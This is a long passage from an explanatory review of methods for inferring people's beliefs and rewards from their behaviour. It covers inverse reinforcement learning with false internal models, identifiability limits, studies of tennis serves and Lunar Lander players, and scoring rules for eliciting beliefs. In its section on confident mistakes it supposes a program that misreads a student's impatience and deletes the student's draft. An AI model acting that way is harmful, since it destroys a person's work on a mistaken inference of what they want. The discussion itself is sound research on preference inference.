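Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the internal model to predict only outcomes that some real action could produce from the same state. This amounts to assuming that the person has mixed up the controls. In the corridor, this restriction would immediately rule out jumps.

### Simulated players with muddled controls

In the simplest simulation, an agent moves around a grid of 49 squares, each of which can be the target, giving 49 possible tasks. The agent confuses its four buttons, and may press "left" when that button really moves it down. Reddy and colleagues gave the method 1,000 attempts at each training task. The recovered model became more accurate as they added tasks. The method recovered the confusion much more easily when it was the same on every square than when it varied from square to square. The restriction to real outcomes helped with the uniform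 confusion and had mixed effects on the varying one.

In a second simulation, the agent ignored inertia, a mistake that people really make. It used arrow keys to steer a point towards a target. The keys controlled acceleration, but the agent thought they controlled velocity and expected the point to stop when it released them. The point therefore swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The method correctly recovered the agent's beliefs that the keys set velocity and that there is no inertia.

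Reddy and colleagues also tested whether a recovered belief helps with inferring an unknown reward. Standard IRL, which assumed that the agent knew what its buttons did, learned the wrong rewards when the agent was mistaken about them. It learned accurate rewards when given the recovered internal model. A variant of an older method, which estimates the reward and the internal model at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

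### Twelve people land a spacecraft

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, each a separate task. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, and the researchers varied which came first.

The internal model had to be a version of the game's own physics, with different settings for seven quantities such as engine power and game speed. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, and the speed that best explained people's play was slower than the real one. This matches what Reddy and colleagues saw in the unassisted rounds, where players often crashed as if they underestimated gravity.

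The assistance uses the recovered model to work out where the player expects the craft to go, and takes the action that will get it there in the real game. It doesn't need to know where the flags are. With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The test statistics imply that the average improvement on each measure was about three times its standard deviation across players, so nearly everyone must have improved. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "I landed between the flags" rose from 1.9 to 4.0, and agreement with "I didn't crash" rose from 1.2 to 3.0. Players also increased their actions from 18 a minute to 84, which helped them keep the craft steady.

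This is good evidence that the recovered model is useful, but weaker evidence that it describes what the players believed. A player who knows how fast the craft falls but reacts too late will also look like someone who expects a slower game. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help players whatever they believe. Reddy and colleagues compared assisted play only with unassisted play, so the study can't separate these explanations. They also suggest that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version of it to save effort.

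Each player's assistance used a model fitted to earlier players. Fitting a model to the player's own rounds afterwards produced the same model, which could mean that the players shared a false belief or a limitation such as slow reactions.

Other researchers have used the same idea in narrower settings. Reddy and colleagues describe work by Rafferty and others, who infer students' misconceptions from how they play educational games, then choose hints based on those misconceptions. That method picks from a fixed list of misconceptions, which avoids the jumping models but can't find a misconception that isn't on the list.

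### Foragers with wrong assumptions

In Lunar Lander, the player can see the full state of the game. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) consider agents who can't see everything that matters and may also be wrong about how the world works. Their method fits a POMDP in which the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans well, but may use the wrong parameters for both.

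Wu and colleagues tested the method on a foraging task that neuroscientists use with animals. Food appears and disappears at random in two boxes, and each box shows a colour that gives a rough clue to whether it contains food. The forager can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. They assume that the forager understands this structure and that the researcher has recorded everything it saw and did. They set the reward for food at 1. The method infers how often the forager thinks food appears and disappears, how reliable it thinks the colours are, how burdensome it finds walking and pressing the button, and what it believes about each box at every moment.

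The fitting alternates between two steps. The first uses the current guess at these numbers to calculate how probable each possible belief was at each moment. The second adjusts the numbers to make those beliefs and the recorded actions more probable. Each round improves the fit, but the process can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

The demonstrator was a simulated agent with known errors. In the first box, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per time step and disappeared with a probability of 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.20 and 0.10. After emptying the box, it would expect food to reappear in 5 steps on average, when the true figure was about 6.7. It would also expect the box, if left alone, to contain food 67% of the time, when the true figure was 75%.

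From 5,000 time steps of behaviour, the method recovered parameters close to the agent's own, and its estimates of the agent's changing beliefs correlated strongly with the real ones. The remaining errors partly cancelled out, because the fitted agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original agent did, which would make it open the boxes more, but it also had a higher penalty for pressing the button. When Wu and colleagues ran a new agent with the fitted parameters, it behaved much like the original. It chose each action about as often, divided its time between the three places in the same way and waited about as long between presses, so comparing behaviour alone would not have revealed the errors. Wu and colleagues expect the errors to shrink with more data.

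*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kwon and others extended the approach to continuous problems in 2020. The 2020 method first trains a single policy on many environments with known parameters, then looks for the parameters that make this policy match the demonstrator. This avoids solving a new decision problem for every hypothesis, but the researcher has to know the range of possible environments in advance.

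All the evidence in the 2018 paper comes from simulations. Wu and colleagues propose using the method on real animals while recording from their brains, because neuroscientists could use a running estimate of an animal's beliefs to decide what to look for in the recordings. With a real animal, though, they would have no list of true beliefs to compare with the estimates.

Some researchers who do have animal data avoid this problem by assuming that the animals' beliefs are correct. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) infer separate rewards for leaders and followers from recordings of animals foraging together. Each animal's actions depend on what it expects the others to do, and the method sets these expectations to match what the others actually did. If a follower misjudged its leader, the mistake would show up as part of the follower's inferred reward. Zhang and colleagues say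 they are looking for rewards compatible with the behaviour, and don't claim to have found the true ones.

### Estimating the reward and the internal model together

When neither the reward nor the internal model is known, a researcher can still estimate both by first deciding how accurate the demonstrator is likely to be. Wei and colleagues put this judgement into the observer's prior. They look for the reward and internal model that maximise the average, over all recorded steps, of

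log P(action taken) + λ log T̂(what happened next)

The first term is higher when the reward and internal model make the demonstrator's actions probable. The second is higher when the internal model predicts what really happened. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If λ is zero, the internal model can be anything that makes the actions look sensible. As λ grows, the internal model has to match what really happened more closely, and the method approaches the rational expectations that economists often assume.

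Wei and colleagues tried three values of λ on an agent that crosses a grid of 25 squares from one corner to the opposite one, moving only along rows and columns. With λ = 0.001, the method inferred an internal model with many diagonal moves towards the goal. It also spread the reward over distant squares and gave the true target a probability of only 21%. With λ at 0.5 and 10, the diagonal moves became rarer, and the true target's probability rose to 43% and 41%, respectively.

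The method wrongly inferred that the agent believed it could move diagonally, although the environment allowed no diagonal moves and the test gave the agent no such belief. This happened because the method could explain the agent's movement toward the corner in two ways: the agent found the corner more attractive, or it thought the corner was easier to reach. A larger λ prevents this error, but it would also make the method miss a false belief that a demonstrator really held.

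Most of the paper is about training good controllers for simulated robots. Wei and colleagues' two algorithms beat the alternatives on six of nine combinations of robot and data. When λ is large, the internal model is accurate where the demonstrator went and pessimistic elsewhere, which makes the controller cautious in unfamiliar situations. This caution is useful for a robot, but the pessimism comes from the method and isn't evidence of what the demonstrator expected there. Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

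### What professional tennis players believe about their serves

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), the tennis study that Rawat and Rust cite, has real demonstrators and a clear reward, which is winning the game. It uses volunteers' records of 3,587 matches played between 1970 and 2018, which include the directions of 548,302 serves. It concentrates on ten pairings of six former world number ones on hard courts, such as Roger Federer serving to Rafael Nadal.

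One player serves throughout a game. Each serve goes to the receiver's left, right or body, and a server who misses gets a second try. To choose well, a server needs to know how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does.

They estimated the true values of these probabilities from the outcomes of the serves. To estimate the server's beliefs, they looked for values that would make the chosen directions close to the best available under the softmax rule, and that would also account for the outcomes. The estimated beliefs therefore depart from the facts only where that helps to explain the choices.

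Federer's first serves to Nadal went left 44% of the time, right 46% and to the body 10%. In the model that fits him best, β is about 180, so he would be about six times as likely to choose one direction over another if he thought it gave him a one-percentage-point better chance of winning the point. A rough calculation that ignores which side of the court he served from implies that he thought left and right were almost exactly equal, and the body less than one percentage point worse. For nine of the ten pairings, though, the true chances of winning the point differed between directions by more than luck would explain.

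Anderson and colleagues then calculated how often each server would win with the best strategy for the true probabilities, and found significant gains for all ten pairings. They attribute the gap mostly to false beliefs, because the players' choices were close to optimal given the beliefs the researchers had estimated.

The estimated beliefs depend on how far ahead the researchers assume a server plans. The table gives the share of games each server won, the share implied by those beliefs under two assumptions about planning, and the share the server would win with the best strategy.

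| Server and receiver | Actually won | Implied by beliefs, planning for the point | Implied by beliefs, planning for the game | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federer to Nadal | 80% | 83% | 75% | 89% |
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% | 88% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% | 87% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 85% | 72% | 94% |

If Nadal plans for the whole game, his serves suggest that he badly underestimates his chances against Federer. If he plans only for the current point, his overall estimate is about right, but he misjudges how the serve directions compare. Planning for the point fitted best for four of the ten pairings, planning for the single serve for three, and planning for the game for one. For the other two, a purely descriptive model without beliefs did better than all three.

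These errors may be smaller than estimated. Earlier studies, including one from 2023 with nearly 500,000 serves, found that different directions won about equally often. Anderson and colleagues found differences mainly because they allowed the chance of winning the point to depend on where the previous serves went. They also had only 100 to 200 games for a typical pairing, and the calculated strategy picks whichever direction looked best in those games, which exaggerates the gain. They tested the strategy on 500 random variations of the probabilities, but these were centred on the same estimates, so the check only partly removes the exaggeration.

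A player who knows that one serve direction is currently better may still vary his serves, because the receiver would soon notice and adapt if he didn't. Anderson and colleagues accept that receivers would adapt, which is why they don't advise players to adopt the calculated strategies. But their model holds the receiver's behaviour fixed, so anyone using it to infer beliefs from serves would mistake the player's caution for a false belief about which direction is better.

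### Asking the players

Anderson and colleagues used no reports from the players. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight members of a university team to point out the best spots to aim for. Each player chose four, two on each side of the court, and an assistant marked them with tape. The players then hit 567 serves at these targets, against a returner who didn't know which target was coming. The researchers sprayed the balls with water so that each bounce left a mark.

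Aiming close to a line makes a serve harder to return but more likely to miss, so the best target depends on how accurate the player is. Sandholtz and colleagues estimated each player's accuracy from the bounces and used it to calculate the best targets. They used data on professionals to estimate the value of a serve landing at each spot, because no such data existed for university players.

There were 64 combinations of player, serve and target, counting first and second serves separately. In 57 of them, the stated target was closer to the lines than the centre of the player's actual serves. In 44, the centre of the serves was also closer to the lines than the best target, though it was much nearer to the best target than the stated target was. The players' serves therefore reflected better judgement than their stated targets did.

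A target near the line is a good choice only for an accurate server. A researcher who inferred the players' beliefs from the tape would conclude that they greatly overrated their accuracy, but the bounces would imply a smaller error. The gap between the tape and the bounces was largest on second serves, where a miss loses the point, even though every player had said that the targets would be the same for both serves. This suggests that the players adjusted for risk without being able to describe the adjustment. But the centre of the bounces may not be where a player was aiming, since someone who aims at the tape and regularly falls short would produce the same pattern.

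### How to test a recovered belief

The easiest test is recovery from simulated data. A researcher gives an agent a known false belief, records its behaviour and checks whether the method recovers the belief. Reddy and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both recovered false beliefs this way. The test should also include agents whose beliefs are accurate, because a method may attribute false beliefs to everyone, as the one used by Wei and colleagues did when λ was very small.

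The test should also include simulated agents that break the method's assumptions. For Lunar Lander, this could be an agent that knows the physics perfectly but responds a fraction of a second late. If the method inferred that this agent expected a slower game, the result for the twelve human players would be weak evidence about their beliefs.

With real people, a researcher can fit a person's beliefs on some tasks and use them to predict what that person will do on a new one. The prediction should beat that of a model with accurate beliefs and a freely chosen β, because random error can explain a lot of bad play. It also helps to choose a task on which competing explanations predict different behaviour. For example, a researcher could pause Lunar Lander and ask the player to mark where the craft will be in two seconds. A player who knows the physics but reacts slowly would mark the right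 place, while one who underestimates gravity would mark a place too high.

Anderson and colleagues suggest field experiments in which players try out the calculated strategies. These would show whether the estimated probabilities are right, but not what the players believed. To test their beliefs, a researcher could show servers the true figures for each serve direction. If false beliefs had caused their choices, the choices should change.

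The remaining test is whether the recovered belief matches what the person reports. In the Lunar Lander study, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 with assistance, while agreement with "My actions were carried out" did not change significantly. This suggests the recovered model captured something about what the players meant to do. But none of the questionnaire's ten statements was about how fast they expected the craft to fall.

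A recovered belief can be right even if it disagrees with a person's report, as it would for the university tennis players. The tape probably better predicts what those players would tell a team-mate to aim for, while the bounces better predict where their next serves will land. A researcher has to decide which of these to predict before choosing a standard for judging the recovered belief.

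## Why behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from rewards

The tennis and Lunar Lander studies could estimate players' beliefs because the researchers already knew what the players wanted. Observers of everyday behaviour rarely know that. If they have to infer the reward as well, more than one pairing of belief and reward will explain the behaviour equally well, and watching more behaviour of the same kind won't show which pairing is right.

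The walker's trip is a bet that the shop is open, and the stake is the effort of the walk. A walker who gives the shop a 30% chance of being open and values the groceries at 10 has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3. So does a walker who gives it a 60% chance and values them at 5. Both would set out if the effort of the walk were 2 on the same scale, and both would stay at home if it were 4. By varying the length of the walk, an observer could measure the expected value exactly, but could not tell which probability and value produced it.

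### Bets whose prizes change value

Economists have traditionally measured beliefs with bets for money. If someone will pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, economists conclude that the person thinks rain is 30% likely. This works only if a dollar is worth the same to the person whether or not it rains. Decision theorists say that utility is state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on what happens.

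*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of a woman who privately thinks her sick husband has a 10% chance of recovering. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar would be worth half as much to her if he died, and that she can buy a ticket that pays $100 if he recovers. The ticket is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to her. Each dollar she pays for it is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 to her on average, so she will pay up to about $18. An observer who assumes a dollar is always worth the same to her will conclude that she gives him an 18% chance. If his death would instead double the value of a dollar to her, she would pay only about $5.

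Offering her more bets on his recovery would not expose the mistake, because the observer's account predicts her answer to each one. As *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains, any other probability fits the same choices if the observer multiplies the utility in each state by the state's true probability and divides by the new one. Her choices can show only that an account with constant utilities would fit, not that it is the right account.

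*State-Dependent Utilities* uses two currencies to illustrate the problem. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if one party wins an election and 200 yen if the other does, and someone is indifferent between winning $1 if the first party wins and $1 if the second does. If a dollar is worth the same to this person whichever party wins, they think the parties are equally likely to win. If a yen is worth the same whichever party wins, they give the first party a two-thirds chance, because the bet on it pays half as many yen. At most one of these assumptions can be true, and the bets don't reveal which. The paper shows how to recover a unique answer, but only by adding preferences about a hypothetical kind of act.

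### Any belief fits if the reward is free

Longer sequences of actions have the same problem. Suppose someone plans with an internal model T₁ and rewards R₁, and follows the softmax choice rule with β = 1. Their values Q and V then satisfy the soft Bellman equation that Reddy and colleagues used. Now take any other internal model, T₂, however strange, and define a new reward:

R₂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − δ Σ T₂(s, a, s′) V(s′)

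Moving the last term to the other side gives the soft Bellman equation for T₂ and R₂, with the same Q and V as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the equation has only one solution for a given model and reward. A person with T₂ and R₂ would therefore have the same Q-values as the first person and choose each action in each state with the same probability.

For the walker who is 90% sure that the shop is open, setting out is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. An observer who attributes some other belief to the walker can keep the 7 by changing what the walk itself is worth:

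| Chance of "open" attributed to the walker | Reward for the walk itself | Value of setting out | Value of setting out once the walker learns the shop is shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3 | 7 | −3 |
| 90% | −2 | 7 | −2 |
| 50% | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 0% | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The walker in the last row knows the shop is shut and goes out for the pleasure of walking. All four accounts predict the same trips until the walker hears the news, but they predict different behaviour afterwards.

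Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a more general result. Take any behaviour that gives every action some chance, any transition function T, and any values V for the states. Exactly one reward fits them all:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + V(s) − δ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Cao and colleagues wanted to recover rewards, so they assumed that the demonstrator knows T. But the theorem holds for every T, including one that the demonstrator wrongly believes. An observer can therefore choose any beliefs and any V and still find a reward that explains the behaviour.

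### More unknowns than observations

Rawat and Rust reach the same conclusion by counting. With S states and A actions, an observer can learn S(A − 1) choice probabilities, since the probabilities in each state add up to one. But they count 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A unknowns, which are the discount factor, the rewards and the transition probabilities.

For example, a person may be at home or at the shop, and can stay or leave in each place. The observer can learn two numbers: how often the person leaves home and how often they leave the shop. The formula gives 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 unknowns, but the transition probabilities for each action in each place add up to one, so only four of the eight are free. That leaves seven unknowns and two observations. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 20 observable probabilities and, after the same correction, 291 unknowns. Watching for longer gives more precise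 estimates of the observable probabilities but doesn't add new ones.

### Rewards that agree until the world changes

Even if the observer knows the person's beliefs and discount factor, the person at home or at the shop has four rewards, one for each action in each place, and the observer has two numbers. (Rawat and Rust's formula includes only two rewards, which amounts to treating one in each state as known.)

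The remaining freedom has a simple form. Choose any number h(s) for each state and define

R_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + δ Σ T(s, a, s′) h(s′) − h(s)

The person receives a bonus for heading towards a state and loses the same amount on leaving it, so no plan gains an advantage. This is known as reward shaping, and Andrew Ng and colleagues described it in 1999.

Suppose the shop is certain to be open, the walk there has a reward of −2, buying the groceries has a reward of 10, and there is no discounting. Let h be 8 at the shop and 0 everywhere else. The reward for the walk becomes −2 + 8 = 6, and the reward for buying the groceries becomes 10 − 8 = 2. The total for the trip is still 8, and at the shop, buying is still better than leaving empty-handed by 10. Both sets of rewards therefore predict the same behaviour.

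Then a flood closes the road, and everyone knows that anyone who sets out will have to turn back. Under the original rewards, the walker would lose 2 by going, so they stay at home. Under the shaped rewards, the walk alone is worth 6, so the walker should go up and down the flooded road all day. The observer has credited the bonus to walking, when it was for reaching the shop. If the observer had credited it to reaching the shop, the flood would have cancelled it and both sets of rewards would still predict the same behaviour. The observer can't tell from behaviour on the open road which version is right.

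Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always fit behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. These rewards describe a person who never thinks ahead. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly make the same assumption. The assumption does no harm if the aim is to copy behaviour in the same surroundings, but a self-driving car that learned such rewards in city traffic might drive badly in the countryside.

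### When the way of planning is also unknown

The discussion so far has assumed that the person plans sensibly from their beliefs and rewards, but people also forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge odds. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use "planner" to mean the whole process that turns a person's rewards into behaviour, including any false beliefs. They show that even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward would still be possible, because the planner could be one that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

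When too many explanations fit, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they are doing at every moment.
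- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst action.

Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each absurd explanation adds only a line or two of code to that shortest program, so it is close to the minimum length. A sensible explanation would have to include a lot more, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for wine, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, but they leave the claim as a conjecture.

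Another of their results, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, is that we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct explanation and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer.

Both results depend on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, although "reasonable" has no agreed definition. I don't think such a language would help an observer much, since finding it would require already knowing the correct explanation.

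Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that a machine would need them too because it can't deduce them from observation alone. Even a weak normative assumption, such as that people usually get some of what they want, would rule out the reversed explanation.

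### An attempt to learn people's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well rewards can be inferred from behaviour under weak assumptions of this kind. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks, and that either the researcher knows the reward on some tasks or the demonstrator is close to optimal. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the learned planner produce the observed behaviour.

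The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents on grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Some agents looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to temptation, and some were overconfident or underconfident about whether their moves would work. Half of the 12 agents also chose actions with softmax noise. The score was the share of the maximum reward that an agent would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards.

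| What the network did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Assumed softmax noise and no other bias | 79.7% |
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67.0% |

Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption, but it made less difference for agents with false beliefs. On the four overconfident and underconfident agents, the version without known rewards scored 86% to 92%, compared with 84% to 91% for the fixed assumption that matched each agent's noise.

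The network was also an imprecise planner. When the agent was optimal, using an exact planner gave a score of 98%, while using the learned planners gave 86% to 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the loss from imprecise planning outweighed the benefit of learning biases, although better networks could change that.

When they learned the planner and the rewards together without starting from an optimal planner, the average score fell to 3%. Yet this version was better than the others at predicting what the agents would do on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect, a planner and a reward can together predict behaviour well even when the reward is useless on its own.

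### Confident mistakes

An observer who narrows down the explanations in advance may exclude the true one. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. They ran IRL on her choices with a model that allowed only for random errors. After six days, the model assigned a very high probability to her not thinking the task was worth the effort, because a rational person who cared would have started at once. When she did the task, the model treated all her choices as noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value.

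A second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never became confident that Alice didn't care. But it would also be wrong if she had waited because she thought the paper would take an hour. Shah and colleagues describe a student who misses a deadline after underestimating the work. A program that explained this by impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

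An agent's reward and current beliefs may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI system that chooses between treatments A and B, and whose beliefs about how well each works for its current patients are exactly right. Of these patients, 40% have good blood pressure. Treatment A helps half of this group and treatment B helps all of it. Each treatment helps a third of the other patients.

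Now suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure, so treatment B may be the wrong choice even though it looks obvious. In one model of the world that fits all the data, B would help 80% of patients and A would help 20%. In another, A would help 80% and B would help 40%. The observer can't tell which model the system is using, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

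The data do limit B's advantage over A, which lies between −40 and +80 percentage points in any model that fits. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. Observing the system in more environments can narrow the limits. If the system learns that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

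### What the remedies cost

Economists usually assume rational expectations, which leaves only the reward to infer. Any false belief then leads to a false inferred reward, as when the walker is wrongly taken to love walking. Some newer methods learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating transition probabilities, but Rawat and Rust explain that these methods still implicitly assume people's expectations are correct.

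Fixing the reward instead works well for games and sports, but few other activities have such a clear aim. Fixing the reward may also not be enough by itself. In the example of the home and the shop, an observer who knew every reward and the discount factor would still have to infer four believed probabilities from two numbers. Reddy and colleagues dealt with this by using several tasks, and Anderson and colleagues by assuming the tennis players could hold only certain beliefs.

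Such restrictions reduce the number of unknowns, to seven in Lunar Lander. However, if the person's real belief isn't among the permitted ones, the method will report whichever permitted belief fits best. If we know what kind of mistake someone makes, their behaviour can even reveal more about their rewards than a rational person's would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards near it are worth, so their behaviour reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

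Another approach is to fix the reward for just one action in each state. If the beliefs and the discount factor are also known, there are as many unknown rewards as choice probabilities, and the observer can calculate all the remaining rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction that set the reward for abandoning a story at zero. They warn that a wrong value for the fixed reward still gives a perfect fit.

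For example, suppose staying at home is worth −3 to the walker because the heating is broken, but the observer assumes it is worth 0. If setting out is worth 7 more than staying, the observer will infer that the groceries are worth 10, when they are really worth about 6.7. Once someone repairs the heating, the observer will still expect setting out to be worth 7 more than staying, but the real difference will be 4.

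An observer who sees the same person act in several environments doesn't have to fix any reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to recover the reward, apart from an added constant, if their transition functions are sufficiently different. Two different discount factors can also be enough. Each environment has its own V, but the same reward must fit both, which removes the freedom that reward shaping leaves. In the flood example, an observer could check whether the walker still sets out.

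Other researchers have worked out how much the environments must vary to recover a reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for doing so from two or three demonstrators who share the reward but act in different environments. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an observer who can choose any environment needs only a few, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

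These results assume that the demonstrator understands every environment. If the walker hasn't heard about the flood, setting out isn't evidence that they love walking. If beliefs can also differ freely between environments, each extra environment in the home-and-shop example adds two observations and four unknown beliefs, so the unknowns outnumber the observations by even more. The observer needs an assumption that connects the beliefs, such as Reddy and colleagues' assumption that the internal model stays the same across tasks. Adding environments doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's argument either, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

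The remaining remedy is a different kind of evidence. An observer could tell the walker that the shop is shut. Setting out would then be worth −3, −2, 2 and 7 under the four accounts in the walker's table, so the walker would probably stay at home under the first two and probably still go under the other two. This works only if the walker believes the news. The observer could also ask the walker whether the shop is open, but would then have to assume how people's answers relate to their beliefs.

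### Predictions that hold for every explanation

Some predictions don't depend on which of the four accounts is right. Suppose someone offers the walker a one-off payment worth 8 for staying at home today. Setting out is worth 7 under every account, so with β = 2 they all predict an 88% chance that the walker will stay.

If the observer knows the beliefs and only the reward is uncertain, predictions about a permanent payment also hold, because the shaping terms still cancel. Predictions are not guaranteed to hold when the effects of actions change, as in the flood. Rawat and Rust cite 2021 work by Kalouptsidi and others that identified important classes of predictions in economic models that hold for every reward consistent with the data. Bellot and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI systems. If a choice is worse than some alternative in every model that fits the behaviour, an observer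 can rule out that choice without knowing which model the system uses.

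## Getting beliefs from what people say

The four accounts of the walker in the previous section all predict the same trips, but each assumes a different belief about how likely the shop is to be open. An observer could ask the walker how likely that is. The answer would show which account is right if the walker is honest and can put the belief into words.

### Paying for honest answers

A scoring rule sets a penalty that depends on the probability a person reports and on what then happens. The rule is proper if people expect the smallest penalty when they report what they really believe. Under the quadratic score, someone who reports a probability r for an event pays (1 − r)² if it happens and r² if it doesn't. If the person believes the probability is p, the expected penalty is

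p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p. Someone with a belief of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

Other penalties that look reasonable can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were just the distance between the report and the outcome, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. The quadratic score avoids this, but it gives people little reason to be precise. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 raises the average penalty by 0.01.

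The formula also assumes that people care only about the average penalty. Suppose the researcher pays $10 minus ten times the penalty. An honest report of 0.7 then pays $9.10 if the event happens and $5.10 if it doesn't, while a report of 0.5 pays $7.50 either way. Risk-averse people will move their reports towards 0.5 to reduce the gap between the two payments. If someone values money by its square root, so that $4 is worth only twice as much as $1, their best report is about 0.65.

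*Inferring Beliefs as Subjectively Uncertain Probabilities* proposes a correction for people's attitudes to risk. People first choose between standard lotteries, which shows how much they dislike risk. They then bet on the event with bookmakers who offer a range of odds. The researcher looks for the beliefs that would lead someone with that attitude to risk to make those bets.

Having a stake in the event causes a different error. The woman with the sick husband gives him a 10% chance of recovering, but a dollar is worth half as much to her if he dies, so a penalty also matters half as much. Her best report is therefore 18%, the same wrong figure as her bets gave. People may also gain from what others believe. If a shopkeeper gains 0.2 × r by reporting a probability r that the shop will survive the year, the best report is 0.1 above the shopkeeper's real belief.

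### Asking for a whole distribution

For a quantity such as film takings, a researcher wants a distribution instead of a single probability. The researcher can get one by asking people for quantiles, such as the amount that half of all films exceed and the amount that only a tenth exceed.

Predictions could not separate the film priors with γ = 1.71 and γ = 2.71, but quantile questions can, because they don't mention takings so far. Asked about films that take at least $10 million, a student with γ = 1.71 would say that half take more than $27 million and a tenth take more than $256 million. A student with γ = 2.71 would say $15 million and $38 million.

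The other common way is to divide the range into bins and ask how likely each one is. Franke, Dablander and colleagues (2016), in *What does the crowd believe?*, checked this method against two simpler ones. They asked 20 people about eight quantities, including the price of a watch, the temperature of a vending-machine coffee and how many of 14 marbles thrown into a pool would sink. For each quantity, every person

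- set 15 sliders, one for each bin, on a scale from "impossible" to "extremely likely";
- gave a single number as an estimate;
- said which of two bins was more likely, for five pairs of bins.

The researchers rescaled each person's slider settings to add up to one, then fitted a model to all three kinds of answer. In the model, the population has a shared distribution for each quantity, each person's belief is a noisy copy of that distribution, and each task has its own rule for turning that belief into an answer.

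The average slider settings were close to the shared distribution that the model inferred, so Franke and colleagues recommend averaging slider settings as a practical way to measure what a crowd believes. Some of this agreement comes from the method itself. The model was fitted to 2,400 slider settings but only 160 numbers and 800 choices, so the sliders had the most influence on the distribution it inferred.

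The fitted model also implies that individuals' beliefs differ a lot. If the shared distribution gives a bin 20%, a typical person's belief is about 10 percentage points higher or lower. Averaging the slider responses across people removes this variation, which is a problem if the goal is to learn what one person thinks.

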